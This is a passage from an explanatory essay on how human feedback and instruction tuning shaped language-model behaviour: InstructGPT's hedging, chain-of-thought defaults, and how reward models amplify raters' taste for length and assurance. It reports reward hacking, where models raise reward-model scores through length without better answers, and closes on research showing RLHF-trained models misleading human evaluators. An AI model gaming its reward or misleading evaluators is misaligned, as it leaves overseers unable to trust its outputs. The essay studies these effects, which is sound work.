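### Too much doubt about a pumpkin

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes said a simple question had no single answer and then offered several, even when one was fairly clear. Human feedback is commonly said to have nearly the opposite effect, making models sound confident because people like confident answers.

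Their example is the question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, which GPT-3 had answered with its confident claim about magnetic pumpkins. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode, but InstructGPT replied that no one could accurately predict the result. It listed seven factors that might matter, including the material of the pumpkin, and then some likely outcomes, the last being that the ball would completely obliterate the pumpkin.

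InstructGPT's answer never uses the seven factors it lists to work anything out, though its length and uncertainty could make it look carefully reasoned at a glance. A reasoned answer could have been shorter and more certain, such as "A cannonball is heavy and fast and a pumpkin is soft, so the pumpkin bursts."

The researchers suspected that the hedging came partly from their having told labellers to reward epistemic humility, which means acknowledging the limits of what one knows. Labellers may therefore have tended to prefer hedged answers, and the reward model could have learned that preference. The printed excerpt from the final-test instructions doesn't include this rule, so labellers may have received it in the training instructions or in conversations with the researchers.

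This explanation fits how a reward model learns. A ranking records that labellers preferred a hedged answer, but not that they preferred it because the question was hard. Unless labellers also rank hedged answers below direct ones on easy questions, the reward model can learn to give hedged answers higher scores on easy questions too.

The researchers didn't test this explanation, for instance by training another model without the instruction. They also didn't count how often InstructGPT hedged too much, and they chose the pumpkin question to illustrate the fault. But the example does not seem to have been a fluke. Evans, Lin and Hilton had noticed many caveats in InstructGPT's answers to TruthfulQA, and *OpenAI's InstructGPT* (Andresen, 2022) describes a talk in which Ouyang still listed inappropriate hedging among the model's weaknesses.

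Caution sometimes helped models avoid falsehoods. One version of the TruthfulQA test included an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Given this instruction, the models trained with RLHF tended to give true but uninformative answers instead of confident falsehoods, while GPT-3 was worse at this.

### Too little doubt about eating socks

Ouyang and colleagues also asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It first wrote that there was no clear answer. It then offered several theories, such as that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, and attributed some of them to "experts". It ended by writing that no hard scientific evidence supported any of them. The answer expresses doubt about every theory but not about the premise that people should eat socks.

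The final-test instructions cover a similar case. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the assistant should reject the premise rather than say that it's "not totally clear". InstructGPT's opening about the socks is close to the reply the instructions rule out.

GPT-3 had also answered as if the premise were true, writing that socks have the taste of enlightenment, so human feedback did not create this fault. The researchers suspected that the training data had too few prompts with false premises for InstructGPT to learn to handle them. They thought adversarial data collection, in which people look for prompts that a model handles badly and add them to its training data, could greatly reduce both this fault and the hedging.

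InstructGPT used similarly cautious language for the pumpkin question, which had a fairly clear answer, and the socks question, which made no sense. In these two answers, at least, the hedging looks more like a style than a measure of the model's uncertainty.

### Certainty in the bias tests

In its tests of social bias, the InstructGPT paper reports that "the instructed models are more certain of their outputs". This certainty concerns the probabilities the models assign, not the wording of their answers, so it does not necessarily contradict the finding about hedging.

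The tests use pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one pair, a mechanic calls to tell a customer that "he", or "she", has completed the repair. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences and measured its certainty by the entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is one sentence's share of the combined probability. An even split gives an entropy of 1, and complete certainty gives 0. A split of 79% to 21% gives about 0.74, and 89% to 11% gives about 0.50. The table shows averages for the models with 175 billion parameters on two sets of sentence pairs, Winogender and CrowS-Pairs. In the "respectful" columns, the prompt also included a request for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion.

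| Model | Winogender | Winogender, respectful | CrowS-Pairs | CrowS-Pairs, respectful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| SFT only | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| RLHF without the pretraining term | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| InstructGPT | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

In context, "instructed" most likely means that the prompt included a request to be respectful. Without that request, InstructGPT was almost exactly as certain as GPT-3. The most certain model in every column was the one trained only to imitate demonstrations, so the table is not evidence that the labellers' rankings increased certainty. The figures also don't measure how sure the models sounded, since a model can strongly favour "he" for a mechanic and still begin its answers with "There is no clear answer".

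### Different instructions for raters

Other developers gave raters much less direction. Anthropic, the AI company that trained the assistant described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), largely let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. It told them that lying isn't helpful and that they should reward only answers that were also honest, but it did not expect them to check many facts. They often preferred answers with web links that did not work.

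Lambert's *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (2023) drew partly on InstructGPT's guidelines but told raters to choose whichever answer they personally found more useful. The instructions have no rule about humility or long answers, so the reward depends more on raters' own tastes. Raters can prefer answers that express less doubt, as *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found in widely used preference datasets.

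The same training procedure can make a model sound more doubtful or more assured, depending on what developers tell raters to reward. InstructGPT's hedging is only suggestive evidence for this, because Ouyang and colleagues did not compare models that differed only in the instructions given to raters. They called for more study of how these instructions affect a model's behaviour.

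## How step-by-step answers went from a prompt to a default

The demonstrations OpenAI published from InstructGPT's training data contain no working before the answer. By early 2023, ChatGPT was writing out full solutions to arithmetic problems without being asked. That change could have come from a new ability or a new default. A model has the ability to reason in writing if some prompt can get it to work through problems and reach the right answers. Its default is what it does when the prompt contains only the question, so a model that can work out a sum may still answer at once.

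### Worked examples in the prompt

The apple problem came from a much larger set of tests. Wei and colleagues wrote eight word problems with worked solutions and put them before each test question. They tested PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. PaLM solved 18% of the problems when the examples gave only answers and 57% when the examples included steps. OpenAI had earlier fine-tuned GPT-3 on similar problems and reached 33%, or 55% with a second model that checked the answers.

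Answering step by step helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly. Performance improved most on harder problems, while on problems that needed a single step it improved very little or got worse.

How people phrased the steps mattered less. Three of the researchers wrote their own versions, one of them also wrote a terse version, and all of these beat direct answers. Examples that contained only an equation helped little on GSM8K, presumably because turning the story into an equation is a large part of the work. The researchers also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA, another Google model, reached the correct answer, and found the reasoning sound in 48. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 23 were nearly right apart from a slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step.

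### A five-word cue

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step". They placed it at the start of the model's answer, so the model continued as if it had already begun to reason. They then fed this reasoning back to the model, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number it wrote.

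One of their test problems concerns a juggler with 16 balls. Half are golf balls, and half of the golf balls are blue. When asked to give the number of blue golf balls immediately, the model answered 8. With the cue, it wrote that there are 8 golf balls and that half of them are blue, so the answer is 4.

Most of their tests used text-davinci-002, a model OpenAI offered to customers. The cue raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. It also raised the accuracy of PaLM, which had no instruction tuning, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. Human feedback therefore did not create the ability, since PaLM had received none and still gained about as much on GSM8K.

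The wording of the cue made a large difference. On MultiArith, "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly less than no cue. The cue did not help on some tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

Some errors came from continuing to reason after reaching the correct answer. In one of Kojima and colleagues' examples, a group of 15 people, including 8 children, eats at a restaurant where adults pay $5 each and children eat free. The model correctly worked out that the 7 adults pay $35, but then added the number of children and answered $43.

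These experiments don't show how text-davinci-002 answered by default. In the comparison without the cue, the prompt ended with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which made it hard for the model to write anything but a number. That phrase discouraged reasoning just as the cue encouraged it, and Kojima and colleagues did not report what the model did without either. The exact phrase could also distort the score. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 12.7% with "The answer (Yes or No) is" and 54.3% with "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50%, so the lower figure must reflect the form of the answers. On MultiArith, changing the phrase moved the score only from 17.7% to 22.7%, far too little to explain the gain from the cue.

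### GPT-3 with and without instruction tuning

The same researchers compared the original GPT-3 with two of OpenAI's instruct models. The table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems that each solved.

| Model | Answer at once | Eight examples, results only | Step-by-step cue | Eight examples with working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 3.3 | 8.1 | 19.0 | 44.3 |
| text-davinci-001 | 8.0 | 14.0 | 47.8 | 36.8 |
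| text-davinci-002 | 17.7 | 33.7 | 78.7 | 93.0 |

The cue worked much better on text-davinci-001 than on GPT-3. But when the prompt contained worked examples (last column), GPT-3 did better, which suggests that instruction tuning had not improved the model's reasoning. GPT-3 could evidently solve many of these problems when the prompt showed the form of a solution, whereas text-davinci-001 needed only a short request. That fits OpenAI's argument that InstructGPT's training mainly unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had.

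The table offers little further evidence about human feedback, because Kojima and colleagues ran each test once and OpenAI had not published how the instruct models' training data differed. Text-davinci-002 belonged to the newer GPT-3.5 series, so its lead over GPT-3 may come as much from a better base model as from anything people taught it. Size also mattered, since three smaller instruct models scored below 5% with or without the cue.

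### How OpenAI trained text-davinci-002

The LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the natural assumption that text-davinci-002 had been trained with reinforcement learning. Kojima and colleagues, like many other researchers, had described it as an InstructGPT model. The post cited OpenAI's remark that the versions available to customers used a slightly different method. Its author had blamed reinforcement learning for the model's odd behaviour for months, and nobody had objected.

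OpenAI later published an index of its models that named the method FeedME. It is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, with no reward model or PPO. The model learns to imitate answers written by people, along with model-written answers that a labeller rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It does not learn directly from the answers that were rejected.

Keeping only the answers that labellers rate highest can still change how often a model shows its working by default. Suppose 10% of the sampled answers to arithmetic questions show their working, and labellers give top marks to half of those but to only a quarter of the direct answers. The answers kept would be 5% of the original sample with working and 22.5% without, so the share with working would rise from 10% to about 18%. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real ones.

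Jan Leike, one of InstructGPT's developers, said that the samples used to train text-davinci-002 came from a mix of models OpenAI had already trained, with probably very few from base models. He did not specify how OpenAI had trained those models, so reinforcement learning may have influenced text-davinci-002 indirectly, through the answers it copied.

Text-davinci-003, which succeeded text-davinci-002 in November 2022, was trained with PPO. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that the new model wrote summaries about 65% longer than its predecessor's. (Scale supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the model.) Asked to summarise an article in one sentence, text-davinci-003 used 42 words on average and text-davinci-002 used 23. Scale compared summaries, reviews and poems, so its results show a change in length but not whether the model reasoned more. The jump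 from 17.7% to 78.7% came from text-davinci-002, which learned by imitation, so it is not evidence of an effect of PPO.

### Reasoning paths in base models

The cue itself might teach the model something. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) removed the cue, gave base models only a question marked with "Q:" and "A:", and changed how the models picked tokens.

In greedy decoding, the usual method in such tests, the model always writes its most probable next token. Wang and Zhou instead made it start with each of its ten most probable first tokens in turn, then continue greedily. This produces ten answers to the same question, which often differ in form because the first token strongly affects whether the model next gives a result or some working.

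In one problem, a glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and the task is to find the price of 16 glasses. The greedy answer from PaLM 2, the successor to PaLM, was "$60.00". Most of the other answers were also 60. But one started with "We", gave the full price of 16 glasses as $80 and the discount on 8 of them as $16, and arrived at the correct $64.

To choose among the ten, the researchers used the model's token probabilities where it writes the final answer:

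Δ = average over the answer's tokens of [ p(most probable token) − p(second most probable token) ]

If the model gives one digit a 50% probability and another 47%, Δ for that token is 0.03, and the model is close to undecided. For the glasses, Δ was 0.029 for the greedy answer and 0.994 for the answer with working. For 88 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, the candidate with the highest Δ contained a chain of thought. Δ is useful here mainly for distinguishing worked answers from guesses. A high Δ does not prove that the reasoning is right, because the model may be building on an earlier mistake.

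Wang and Zhou called the whole procedure CoT-decoding. On GSM8K, it raised the PaLM 2 base model's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% that the instruction-tuned version scored with greedy decoding. Taking the most common of ten randomly sampled answers gave only 40.6%, because nearly all the samples began with a direct answer. The next table shows accuracy for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model. In the "Year parity" task, the model must say whether a celebrity was born in an odd or even year.

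| Test | Base, greedy | Base, CoT-decoding | Instruct, greedy | Instruct, CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.9 | 25.1 | 31.2 | 38.2 |
| MultiArith | 14.3 | 45.7 | 37.8 | 66.5 |
| Year parity | 35.0 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 73.5 |

On two of the three tests, the base model with CoT-decoding did better than the instruct model with greedy decoding. Much of the benefit of instruction tuning on those tests came from making the model more likely to start with the working. Tuning also added something else, because the instruct model did better when both models used CoT-decoding. Wang and Zhou found that instruct models still sometimes tried to answer directly, which is why CoT-decoding helped them too.

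The hidden reasoning is limited to fairly easy problems. PaLM 2 could usually find a correct path when the solution took one or two steps, but it began to struggle at three. When the task was to track a coin through two possible flips, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94%, but with four it raised accuracy only from 48% to 55%. On multi-step arithmetic, the model tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations. For artificial tasks like these, worked examples in the prompt seem to teach the model a method, whereas for ordinary word problems they mostly bring out a method it already has.

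These base models are also newer than GPT-3. Their training text may include worked solutions from the web that people or AI assistants wrote after chain-of-thought prompting became popular, so the results don't establish how much reasoning was available in the base models of 2020.

### Fine-tuning with and without worked solutions

If a base model can already give both short and step-by-step answers, fine-tuning can favour either. Chung, Hou and colleagues at Google tested this in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022) by fine-tuning PaLM on more than 1,800 tasks to produce Flan-PaLM. Most of the tasks had short answers, like those in the original FLAN, but nine of the datasets included written reasoning.

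They compared fine-tuning mixtures with and without those nine datasets. Fine-tuning only on tasks without written reasoning improved the models' direct answers on tests they had not seen in training, but made them much worse when the test called for a chain of thought. With the nine datasets added, the models improved on both kinds of test.

This is better evidence than the comparison of GPT-3 with its instruct versions, because the researchers controlled the data and changed one ingredient. It supports the suspicion that training on thousands of short answers makes a model stop showing its work, and it shows that this is easy to prevent. The training used no human preferences, so a loss of reasoning after instruction tuning isn't by itself evidence that the reward caused it.

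### ChatGPT reasons without being asked

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *When do you need Chain-of-Thought Prompting for ChatGPT?*, included the condition that Kojima and colleagues had left out. They gave ChatGPT each question in three ways: alone, followed by a phrase like "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and followed by the step-by-step cue. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

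| Test | Question alone | "The answer is" | Step-by-step cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 91.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| GSM8K | 75.8 | 44.0 | 74.4 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 53.5 | 31.1 | 53.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.3 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 27.7 | 30.7 | 58.9 |

On GSM8K the cue added nothing, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps. One problem describes a tower of 32 blocks with 4 blue ones, twice as many yellow ones and an unknown number of red ones. Given only the question, ChatGPT set up the equation 12 + R = 32 and solved it to get 20, while GPT-3 answered "16 red blocks."

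The phrase "the answer is" lowered ChatGPT's score on GSM8K by almost 32 points. A researcher who used that phrase as a neutral baseline would have wrongly concluded that ChatGPT still needed the step-by-step cue to reason, because the phrase itself was suppressing the reasoning.

Comparing ChatGPT's 75.8% with text-davinci-002's 10.4% would also be misleading, because the older model had been prompted to answer at once. When ChatGPT was prompted the same way, it scored 44.0%. With the step-by-step cue, ChatGPT scored 74.4% and text-davinci-002 scored 40.7%. ChatGPT was about 34 points better under both prompts, so it had become more capable at this kind of problem, and its default had also changed.

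### Swapping balls

The default had not changed on the task of tracking shuffled objects. In one problem, Alice starts with a brown ball, Bob with a red one and Claire with a purple one. They swap balls three times, and the question is which ball Bob has at the end.

| Step | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | brown | red | purple |
| Bob and Claire swap | brown | purple | red |
| Alice and Claire swap | red | purple | brown |
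| Alice and Bob swap | purple | red | brown |

Given only the question, ChatGPT wrongly answered "(A) brown ball" and showed no working. With the cue, it went through the swaps and chose the red ball. Its last step mistakenly gives Alice the brown ball, which Claire is holding by then, but this didn't affect the result because the question was about Bob.

On 750 such problems, ChatGPT got 27.7% right without the cue and 58.9% with it. Guessing among the three options would give 33%. On another task, which asks for the last letters of four names joined together, the cue raised accuracy from about 3% to 70%. ChatGPT could clearly track objects and join letters in writing at least some of the time, but it didn't do so unless someone asked.

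This explanation doesn't fit every low score. On coin flips, ChatGPT scored only 34.0% even with the cue, while Kojima and colleagues had reported 91.4% for text-davinci-002. Since the answer is either yes or no, a score so far below 50% suggests a problem with the form of the answers or with how the researchers read them.

### Why arithmetic and not swaps

Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on arithmetic problems together with instructions to solve them step by step. On this account, ChatGPT memorised the instruction and follows it whenever it recognises a question as arithmetic. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's GPT-4 report, which mentions training on problems from GSM8K and a harder set called MATH. They suspect OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT, though the company had not confirmed it.

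ChatGPT seems more likely to have learned a habit of showing its working in arithmetic than to have memorised the answers to GSM8K's test questions. If it had memorised them, it should have been able to give them at once, but it scored 44.0% when pushed to do so and 75.8% when free to write. The gap suggests that it needed the steps for many problems, though memorised answers could still account for part of the 44.0%.

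Web text could also have contributed to this habit. Textbooks and homework websites are full of worked arithmetic but contain far less about people swapping balls. This fits with Wang and Zhou, who found correct reasoning more readily on familiar kinds of problem. But base models mostly answer GSM8K questions directly, so web text probably isn't enough to make reasoning the default, and some later stage of training must have made models more likely to show their working.

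That stage could have been the demonstrations, if OpenAI's trainers wrote out solutions when they played the assistant in maths conversations. It could also have been the ranking, if they preferred answers they could follow line by line. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell these apart, because the company published neither the data nor the intermediate models. Flan-PaLM shows that a modest share of worked solutions can have a large effect, so a memorised instruction is not needed to explain the step-by-step answers.

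The multiple-choice format is a less likely explanation. The ball problems list options and so invite a letter as the reply, but AQuA's algebra problems do too. ChatGPT scored just as well on AQuA without the cue as with it, and much worse when pushed to answer immediately, which suggests that it was already reasoning without the cue. The subject of the question seems to have triggered the written steps.

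### Copying the steps of a stronger model

Once strong models wrote good explanations, developers could use these as demonstrations in place of answers written by people. *Orca 2: Teaching Small Language Models How to Reason* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft researchers turned a prompt into a default directly. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions for each kind of task, which called for step-by-step reasoning on some tasks and a direct answer on others. They then replaced the detailed instructions with a generic one and trained models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to reproduce GPT-4's replies.

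The small model is therefore trained on a question and a reply that follows a particular strategy, without the instructions that produced the reply. Mitra and colleagues call this prompt erasing. To predict the reply well, the model has to learn which strategy suits the question. Orca 2's training used no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so imitation alone can produce a default that varies with the task.

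However, the small model learns the larger one's flaws along with its methods. If GPT-4 writes a fluent explanation for a wrong answer and nobody checks it, that explanation becomes a training example.

### Where the steps help

By 2024, models wrote out their reasoning so often that researchers had to ask them not to. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) note in *To CoT or not to CoT?* that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote chains of thought by default when given reasoning problems. To get direct answers for comparison, they used prompts such as "immediately generate the answer" and checked that the answer came early in the reply.

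Across 1,218 comparisons from 110 research papers, chains of thought raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking coin flips, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with a chain of thought and 56.1 without.

Papers may be more likely to report a method when it works, so the researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves and found the same pattern. Scores rose by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but little or not at all on questions about common sense, language understanding and reading. Scores also improved on MMLU, a broad exam covering dozens of subjects, but as much as 95% of that gain came from questions where either the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign.

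To find out why, Sprague and colleagues split problems into planning and execution. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and execution is doing the division to get 40. They had models write the plan as a short computer program, then compared three ways to get the answer: the model gave it at once, the model worked through the program in writing, or a computer ran the program.

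Writing a plan and then answering directly brought only part of the improvement. Working through the program in writing did much better, and running it on a computer usually did better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, as they did in Nye and colleagues' scratchpad tests of addition.

If that is right, reasoning through every question by default wastes computation, and a direct answer to a question about common sense is not necessarily a fault. But most of the datasets have short answers that a program can check, and the tests did not cover long-term planning. The tests also concern chains of thought produced by prompting, so they don't show what a model might gain on other subjects from training that rewards long reasoning. Sprague and colleagues called for models with more training of that kind.

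### Whether the cue still helps

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mistral AI built Mathstral for mathematical reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is a general model that does well on reasoning tests, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without special training for reasoning. The last column of the table gives the best result with examples from GSM8K's training set.

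| Model | Question alone | Step-by-step cue | Worked examples (best result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8 | 86.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6 | 90.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3 | 81.4 | 80.3 |

The step-by-step cue had once added 61 points on MultiArith and 30 on GSM8K. Now it added 2.3 points for the two models with a strong background in reasoning, though it still added 14 for Llama. So instruct models of similar size and age still varied a good deal in how much they reasoned step by step by default.

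Worked examples, the original form of chain-of-thought prompting, lowered Mathstral's accuracy by almost 10 points. Pushkin and colleagues attribute this to distraction, since the model has to copy the style of the examples as well as solve the problem. Their other results support this explanation. When the examples were solutions Mathstral had written itself, its accuracy stayed at about 82% to 84%, close to its score with no examples. Evidently, a reasoning format that guided GPT-3 can interfere with a model that has learned its own.

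The scoring method can also create or hide a large effect. GSM8K's solutions end with four hash signs and a number. When the researchers gave Qwen one example and looked for that pattern in its replies, it scored 3.0%, because 96.5% of the replies had no answer in that form. When they asked Qwen to state the final number from the same solutions, it scored 86.9%.

The study covers one test and fairly small models that were two years old when it appeared. The strongest models of 2026 are far larger, and developers have trained many of them with verifiable rewards to reason at length before they answer, so the cue probably helps them even less.

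Llama's remaining weakness is that it can give an answer before working through the problem. Asked how much water is in a mixture of two drinks, it began its reply with "16 liters." The correct answer is 15 litres. Llama's explanation included the correct calculation, 6 + 9 = 15, but continued for several more lines and ended at 16 again. Mathstral wrote its steps first and got 15. Pushkin and colleagues chose this problem to show the contrast between the two models, and they note that Llama sometimes reasons well without the cue.

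## How raters' taste for length and assurance reached the models

The reward model turns raters' choices into a difference between scores, and reinforcement learning then magnifies that difference, so a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the model.

Suppose a model can give the same answer in two versions. One states it outright, and the other adds "I think, but I'm not certain". Raters pick the assured version 55% of the time. By the preference formula, the reward model matches their choices if the two scores differ by

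r(assured) − r(hedged) = log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

In the ideal solution to the training objective, with β at 0.1, this gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the assured version by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A model that started out using both versions equally often would end up using the assured one 88% of the time.

The same calculation works for any starting preference, since it raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β. The model would match the raters if β were 1, but a β of 0.1 raises their odds to the tenth power.

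| Raters who pick the assured version | Model's use of it after ideal training (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 69% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |

This example doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Even if 45% of the raters' choices came from people who wanted to know when the model was unsure, the trained model would seldom tell them.

### Why real training differs from the ideal

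The 88% is only an illustration, because the reward model has to learn the 0.2 gap from answers that also differ in content, length and accuracy. It can miss a small preference or exaggerate it, as Stiennon and colleagues' reward model did with length.

Developers also stop training well short of the ideal solution. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" in a 2024 post quoted by Willison. He wrote that developers can't run RLHF for long, because the model soon learns to get high scores without giving better answers.

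The strength of the effect depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on β. Some developers divide rewards by their standard deviation during training. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the gap of 0.2 becomes 0.4 and the ideal share rises from 88% to 98%. If it is 2, the gap becomes 0.1 and the share falls to 73%.

Finally, because the same weights produce every answer, a model that earns higher scores for an assured tone on history questions may also use that tone on medical questions, even if raters would have preferred more caution there.

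### How much of the gain was length

A preference for length is the easiest to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained versions of Llama-7B, a small model from Meta, on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD contains conversations in which a model was told to write both a better and a worse reply.

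PPO made the answers longer on all three. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared scores within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

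L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens scores 1 and an answer of 78 tokens scores 0.5, regardless of content. The last two columns of the table show how often a simulated judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the SFT model it started from.

| Data | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
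|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward that did not depend on the question worked about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. But the judges were 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models, which may themselves be biased toward longer answers, so this doesn't show that people would have judged the same way.

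The 2% for WebGPT is also somewhat uncertain, because few answers from before and after training were similar enough in length to compare. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15%. The figure for Stack is probably higher because its answers were already near the length limit before training, which left less to gain by writing more.

Even training with the length-only reward did more than lengthen answers. On WebGPT, it produced answers that averaged 118 tokens, about half the length of those from standard PPO, and won 56% of the time. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the SFT model, the average rose to 141 tokens but the win rate was only 48%. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training increased the length to 167 tokens but lowered the win rate to 53%. The researchers suspect that the penalty discourages repetition,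 which is improbable under the starting model, and so pushes the model to fill the space with more description.

### Attempts to correct for length

Singhal and colleagues tried several corrections to PPO. On WebGPT, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the judge still chose the new answers over those from standard PPO 49% of the time. Leaving long answers out of the training updates gave an average of 127 tokens and a win rate of 48%, and tripling the KL penalty gave 120 tokens and 45%.

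No correction worked everywhere. Subtracting points for length, the most obvious remedy, stopped the reward from rising on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD it shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of the time against those from standard PPO. Every correction that trained successfully still left answers longer than they had been before PPO.

That pointed to the reward models as the source of the problem. Longer answers won only slightly more often than shorter ones in the training comparisons, yet the WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length (1 would be a perfect match). So some of the magnification of raters' preference for length happens before reinforcement learning begins. A network can detect length more easily than it can detect accuracy.

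The researchers next balanced the comparisons so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. The correlation disappeared on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting raters' choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little except length. Adding artificial comparisons to the training data worked better, halving the correlation to 0.35 and leaving accuracy at 62.5%.

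### Longer reasoning or only longer prose

Raters' taste for length could in principle have encouraged written reasoning, since reasoning makes an answer longer, but a reward for length gives 50 tokens of trivia after a result the same score as 50 tokens of reasoning before it. The model then lengthens its answers in whatever way it already tends to. It may well solve an arithmetic problem in steps, but when asked for a historical date, it is more likely to add background that the date doesn't depend on.

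Singhal and colleagues did not measure where the result appeared in an answer, so we can't tell from their experiments which kind of length grew. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They trained two small models with PPO and a general reward model. The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Prompt | Before PPO | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
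| Llama3-8B | Answer at once | 12.2% | 11.0% |
| Llama3-8B | Think step by step | 54.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Answer at once | 9.0% | 9.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Think step by step | 57.9% | 58.0% |

Preference training with PPO greatly improved Llama's written solutions but not its direct answers. It had no effect on Mistral's solutions, so it doesn't always help. Both models were asked to show steps, so the results don't show whether the training made either of them more likely to do so unprompted. Llama's improvement is hard to explain as padding, because extra prose would not have produced more correct answers.

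Raters' preference for longer answers therefore seems to have allowed reasoning without requiring it. Developers who wanted a model to show its working before the result had to rely on the demonstrations, or on raters who checked the results.

### Assured wording and missed errors

Assurance is harder to measure than length, but it may matter more because it can affect whether raters notice mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those marked in more careful annotations. Crowdworkers missed more of the factual errors when the wording was assertive. They also found that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and they offered preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive.

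A confident tone does more harm to training when it distorts raters' judgment of accuracy than when raters simply like it. If they liked the tone but still noticed every error, a developer could collect separate accuracy ratings and use them to correct the reward. When the tone distorts those ratings too, the correction has the same bias as the reward.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty in the comparisons developers use for preference training. They also tested deployed models, which rarely volunteered any doubt, even when wrong. When prompted to express their confidence, the models got an average of 47% of their confident answers wrong. In a separate experiment, people relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not they expressed certainty.

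Raters in existing comparisons may have marked down hedged answers for their content rather than their doubt, since weak models may hedge most when they have little to offer. Hosking and colleagues deliberately varied the tone, so their experiment gives stronger evidence on whether raters dislike doubt itself.

### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how the effect carried over to the trained model. They used questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and programming problems from the APPS dataset, both of which have known answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. The researchers then compared the participants' judgments of answers from before and after RLHF.

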